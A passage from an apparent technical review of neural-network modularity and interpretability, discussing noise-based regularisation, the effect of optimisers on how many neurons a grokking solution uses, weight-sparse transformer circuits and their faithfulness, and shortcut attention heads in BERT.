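Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, took a different idea from biology. Real neurons are noisier when they are more active. If the noise in neuron $i$ has variance $\sigma^2|h_i|^{\alpha}$, where $h_i$ is its activation, then the expected squared error it causes in the next layer is

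$$\sigma^2\sum_i |h_i|^{\alpha}\sum_k W_{ki}^2,$$

where $W_{ki}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $k$. With $\alpha=0$ the noise is the same at every level of activity, with $\alpha=1$ it resembles the Poisson noise of real neurons, and with $\alpha=2$ it is proportional to the activation.

The rotated pair of neurons shows what this favours. Suppose an image contains only digit evidence, with $a=4$ and $b=0$. If each cue has its own neuron, the activations are 4 and 0. After the rotation, both are 2.83. The squared outgoing weights of each neuron add up to 1 in both arrangements, so these are the errors, leaving out $\sigma^2$:

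| Noise | One neuron per cue | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ($\alpha=0$) | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson ($\alpha=1$) | 4 | 5.66 |
| Proportional ($\alpha=2$) | 16 | 16 |

Constant noise has the same effect as a penalty on squared weights, which rotation doesn't change. This is why ordinary weight decay doesn't separate the cues. With Poisson noise, one neuron per cue gives a lower error here, but only because the cues occur separately. When they occur together with $a=4$ and $b=2$, the error is 6 with one neuron per cue and slightly lower, 5.66, with the rotated arrangement.

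This example is linear, and an activation function changes the result. Qian and colleagues trained networks with a variant of the ReLU to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. The connections in every layer formed four separate blocks with Poisson or proportional noise, but not with constant noise or no noise. Adding the formula to the loss worked as well as adding the noise itself, and avoided the drop in accuracy that strong noise caused. Tanh and sigmoid networks became less modular than ReLU networks, in line with Saha and colleagues' results.

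The method needs a lot of data. The network can learn that an output doesn't depend on three of the four inputs only if it has examples close enough together to show that changing those inputs has no effect. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed grows roughly as $Dm^D$, where $D$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the number of examples needed for one input. If $m$ is 10, four inputs need about 40,000 examples.

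The digit and pattern rules share both their pixels and their labels, so a network can't keep them in separate blocks from input to output. Two further experiments come closer to that case. In one, the task required mixing two of the inputs before applying the functions, and the network mixed them in its first layer and kept the later layers in four blocks. In the other, the task required mixing two of the functions' results, which the network kept apart until its last layer. A penalty like this might therefore confine the sharing between digits and patterns to the two ends of the network, although separating a digit from a grid is much harder than undoing a rotation.

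A modular network can still learn the wrong rule. Qian and colleagues built networks with a separate module for each of two inputs and trained them on a bell-shaped function, using only examples where the inputs had the same sign. Most of the networks also gave correct outputs when the signs differed. But in about two or three runs out of 20, the network learned another function that fitted the training examples equally well and was wrong elsewhere.

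### The learning rule

The choice of training algorithm can change how many neurons carry a solution without changing the solution itself. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add modulo 31. They measured the effective number of neurons in a layer as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

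where $a_j$ is the size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights. Four neurons with sizes 1, 1, 1 and 1 count as four, while four with sizes 3, 1, 0 and 0 count as 1.6.

A network trained with Adam had about 154 effective neurons in its first hidden layer. The number rose to 254 when the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every neuron's incoming weights received a gradient of the same size, in the same direction as before. Both networks used the same circle algorithm, and accuracy on unseen sums was 99.8% with Adam and 97.6% with the rescaled gradients. The same change also spread the solution over nearly all the neurons when it was made after a network had already learned addition.

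The cause is a balance between the gradient and weight decay, which also drives the competition between frequencies in Ding and colleagues' networks. A neuron stays in use only if its gradients are large enough to counteract the decay. When Sager and colleagues adjusted each neuron's weight decay and left the gradients alone, this also brought 99% of the neurons into use. When they equalised the gradients but kept each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay unchanged, the figure was 57%, close to the original 61% in those runs. These results are good evidence that a neuron's use depends on this ratio rather than on the size of the gradient alone.

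Results from eight other optimisers fitted the same explanation. Seven of them, including Muon, kept between 47% and 61% of the neurons in effective use. Nero, which adjusts the gradient of each neuron separately, kept 99%.

The two kinds of solution have different strengths:

| | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons removed before accuracy fell below 50%, most harmful first | 23 | 61 |
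| Neurons removable with accuracy above 90%, smallest outgoing weights first | 62% | 20% |
| Passes through the data to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |

Learning subtraction from scratch took 1,410 passes, so only the concentrated network benefited from learning addition first. Much of its advantage came from its unused neurons, which were available for the new task.

A solution that uses more neurons is not necessarily harder to separate. If each neuron responds to one frequency, an experimenter could remove one frequency's neurons from either network. Sager and colleagues varied the size of the solution but did not test whether its circuits could be ablated one at a time. Their results mean that the number of neurons in a circuit depends partly on the optimiser, so researchers who compare circuit sizes across tasks should use the same learning rule throughout.

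The learning rule can also determine whether a network finds the general solution. Sign-SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient, memorised the training sums but still had near 0% accuracy on unseen sums after 15,000 passes.

### Removing most of the weights

OpenAI researchers tried to get small circuits by training *weight-sparse transformers*, which have very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models to predict Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

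The researchers then trained masks to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. At the same overall loss, circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and nine connections. Mean-ablating everything outside a circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing the circuit severely harmed performance.

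*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' true computations. This could happen if the mask ablates nodes whose effects cancel, a problem that Bushnaq and colleagues use an adversary to address in parameter decomposition. The remaining circuit would be small, readable and accurate but would work differently from the intact model.

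In the original paper, the researchers partly concede the point, describing mean ablation as an imperfect measure of faithfulness and calling for a stricter test. They also have one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the mask. The circuit for counting nested brackets averages over the preceding text, so they predicted that very long lists would dilute the count, and the unpruned model did make that mistake. This is convincing for that circuit, but they examined only three circuits by hand.

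A later paper, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), examines whether individual weights make sense over the whole training distribution rather than on a chosen task. This is relevant to whether the models are readable, but it doesn't establish that a circuit found by pruning is faithful. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues more narrowly for the approach, on the grounds that it guarantees sparse interactions with no interference between features.

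The guarantee is expensive. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

### When one rule is built on another

In the cases so far, the rules have been alternatives or have worked side by side. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, found a case where one rule depends on the other. They studied BERT, an early language model, which had been trained further to judge whether one sentence implies another. A common shortcut is to answer yes if the sentences share most of their words. This often works, but it gives the wrong answer for "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", which share all their words although the first doesn't imply the second.

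Masks with 12 different random seeds were used to find subnetworks with half the components removed. All 12 subnetworks were within about three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on one kind of misleading sentence ranged from 4% to 50%. This variation could suggest that the model contained several competing rules in different places.

But the subnetworks overlapped. Nine attention heads appeared in every one of them, and also in every smaller subnetwork that relied on the shortcut alone. Four of the nine attended to words that occur in both sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues removed some of these heads from the full model:

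| Heads removed | Ordinary examples | Sentences with subject and object swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| The most important core head | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three core heads | 80.4% | 3.6% |

Removing the heads that serve the shortcut nearly destroyed the better rule, whereas it should have helped on the swapped sentences if the rules were independent. This is probably because a network has to match up the words in two sentences before it can compare their roles, so the better rule uses the shortcut's output. The model also needed more components as it learned to handle misleading sentences, whereas the sparse-parity networks of Merrill and colleagues needed fewer as they generalised.

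This is at best a single dissociation. Removing the additional heads leaves the shortcut working, but removing the shortcut's heads breaks both rules. An experimenter therefore could not delete the shortcut and keep the better rule by removing heads.

Bhaskar and colleagues removed whole attention heads, and removing smaller parts might separate word matching from the tendency to answer yes when many words match. They found similar patterns in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but warn that much larger models may generalise differently. BERT had also learned a lot about language before this training, so the word-matching heads may already have existed. The digit and pattern rules are less likely to depend on each other in this way, because memorising a grid's label doesn't help a network recognise the shape of a handwritten 7.
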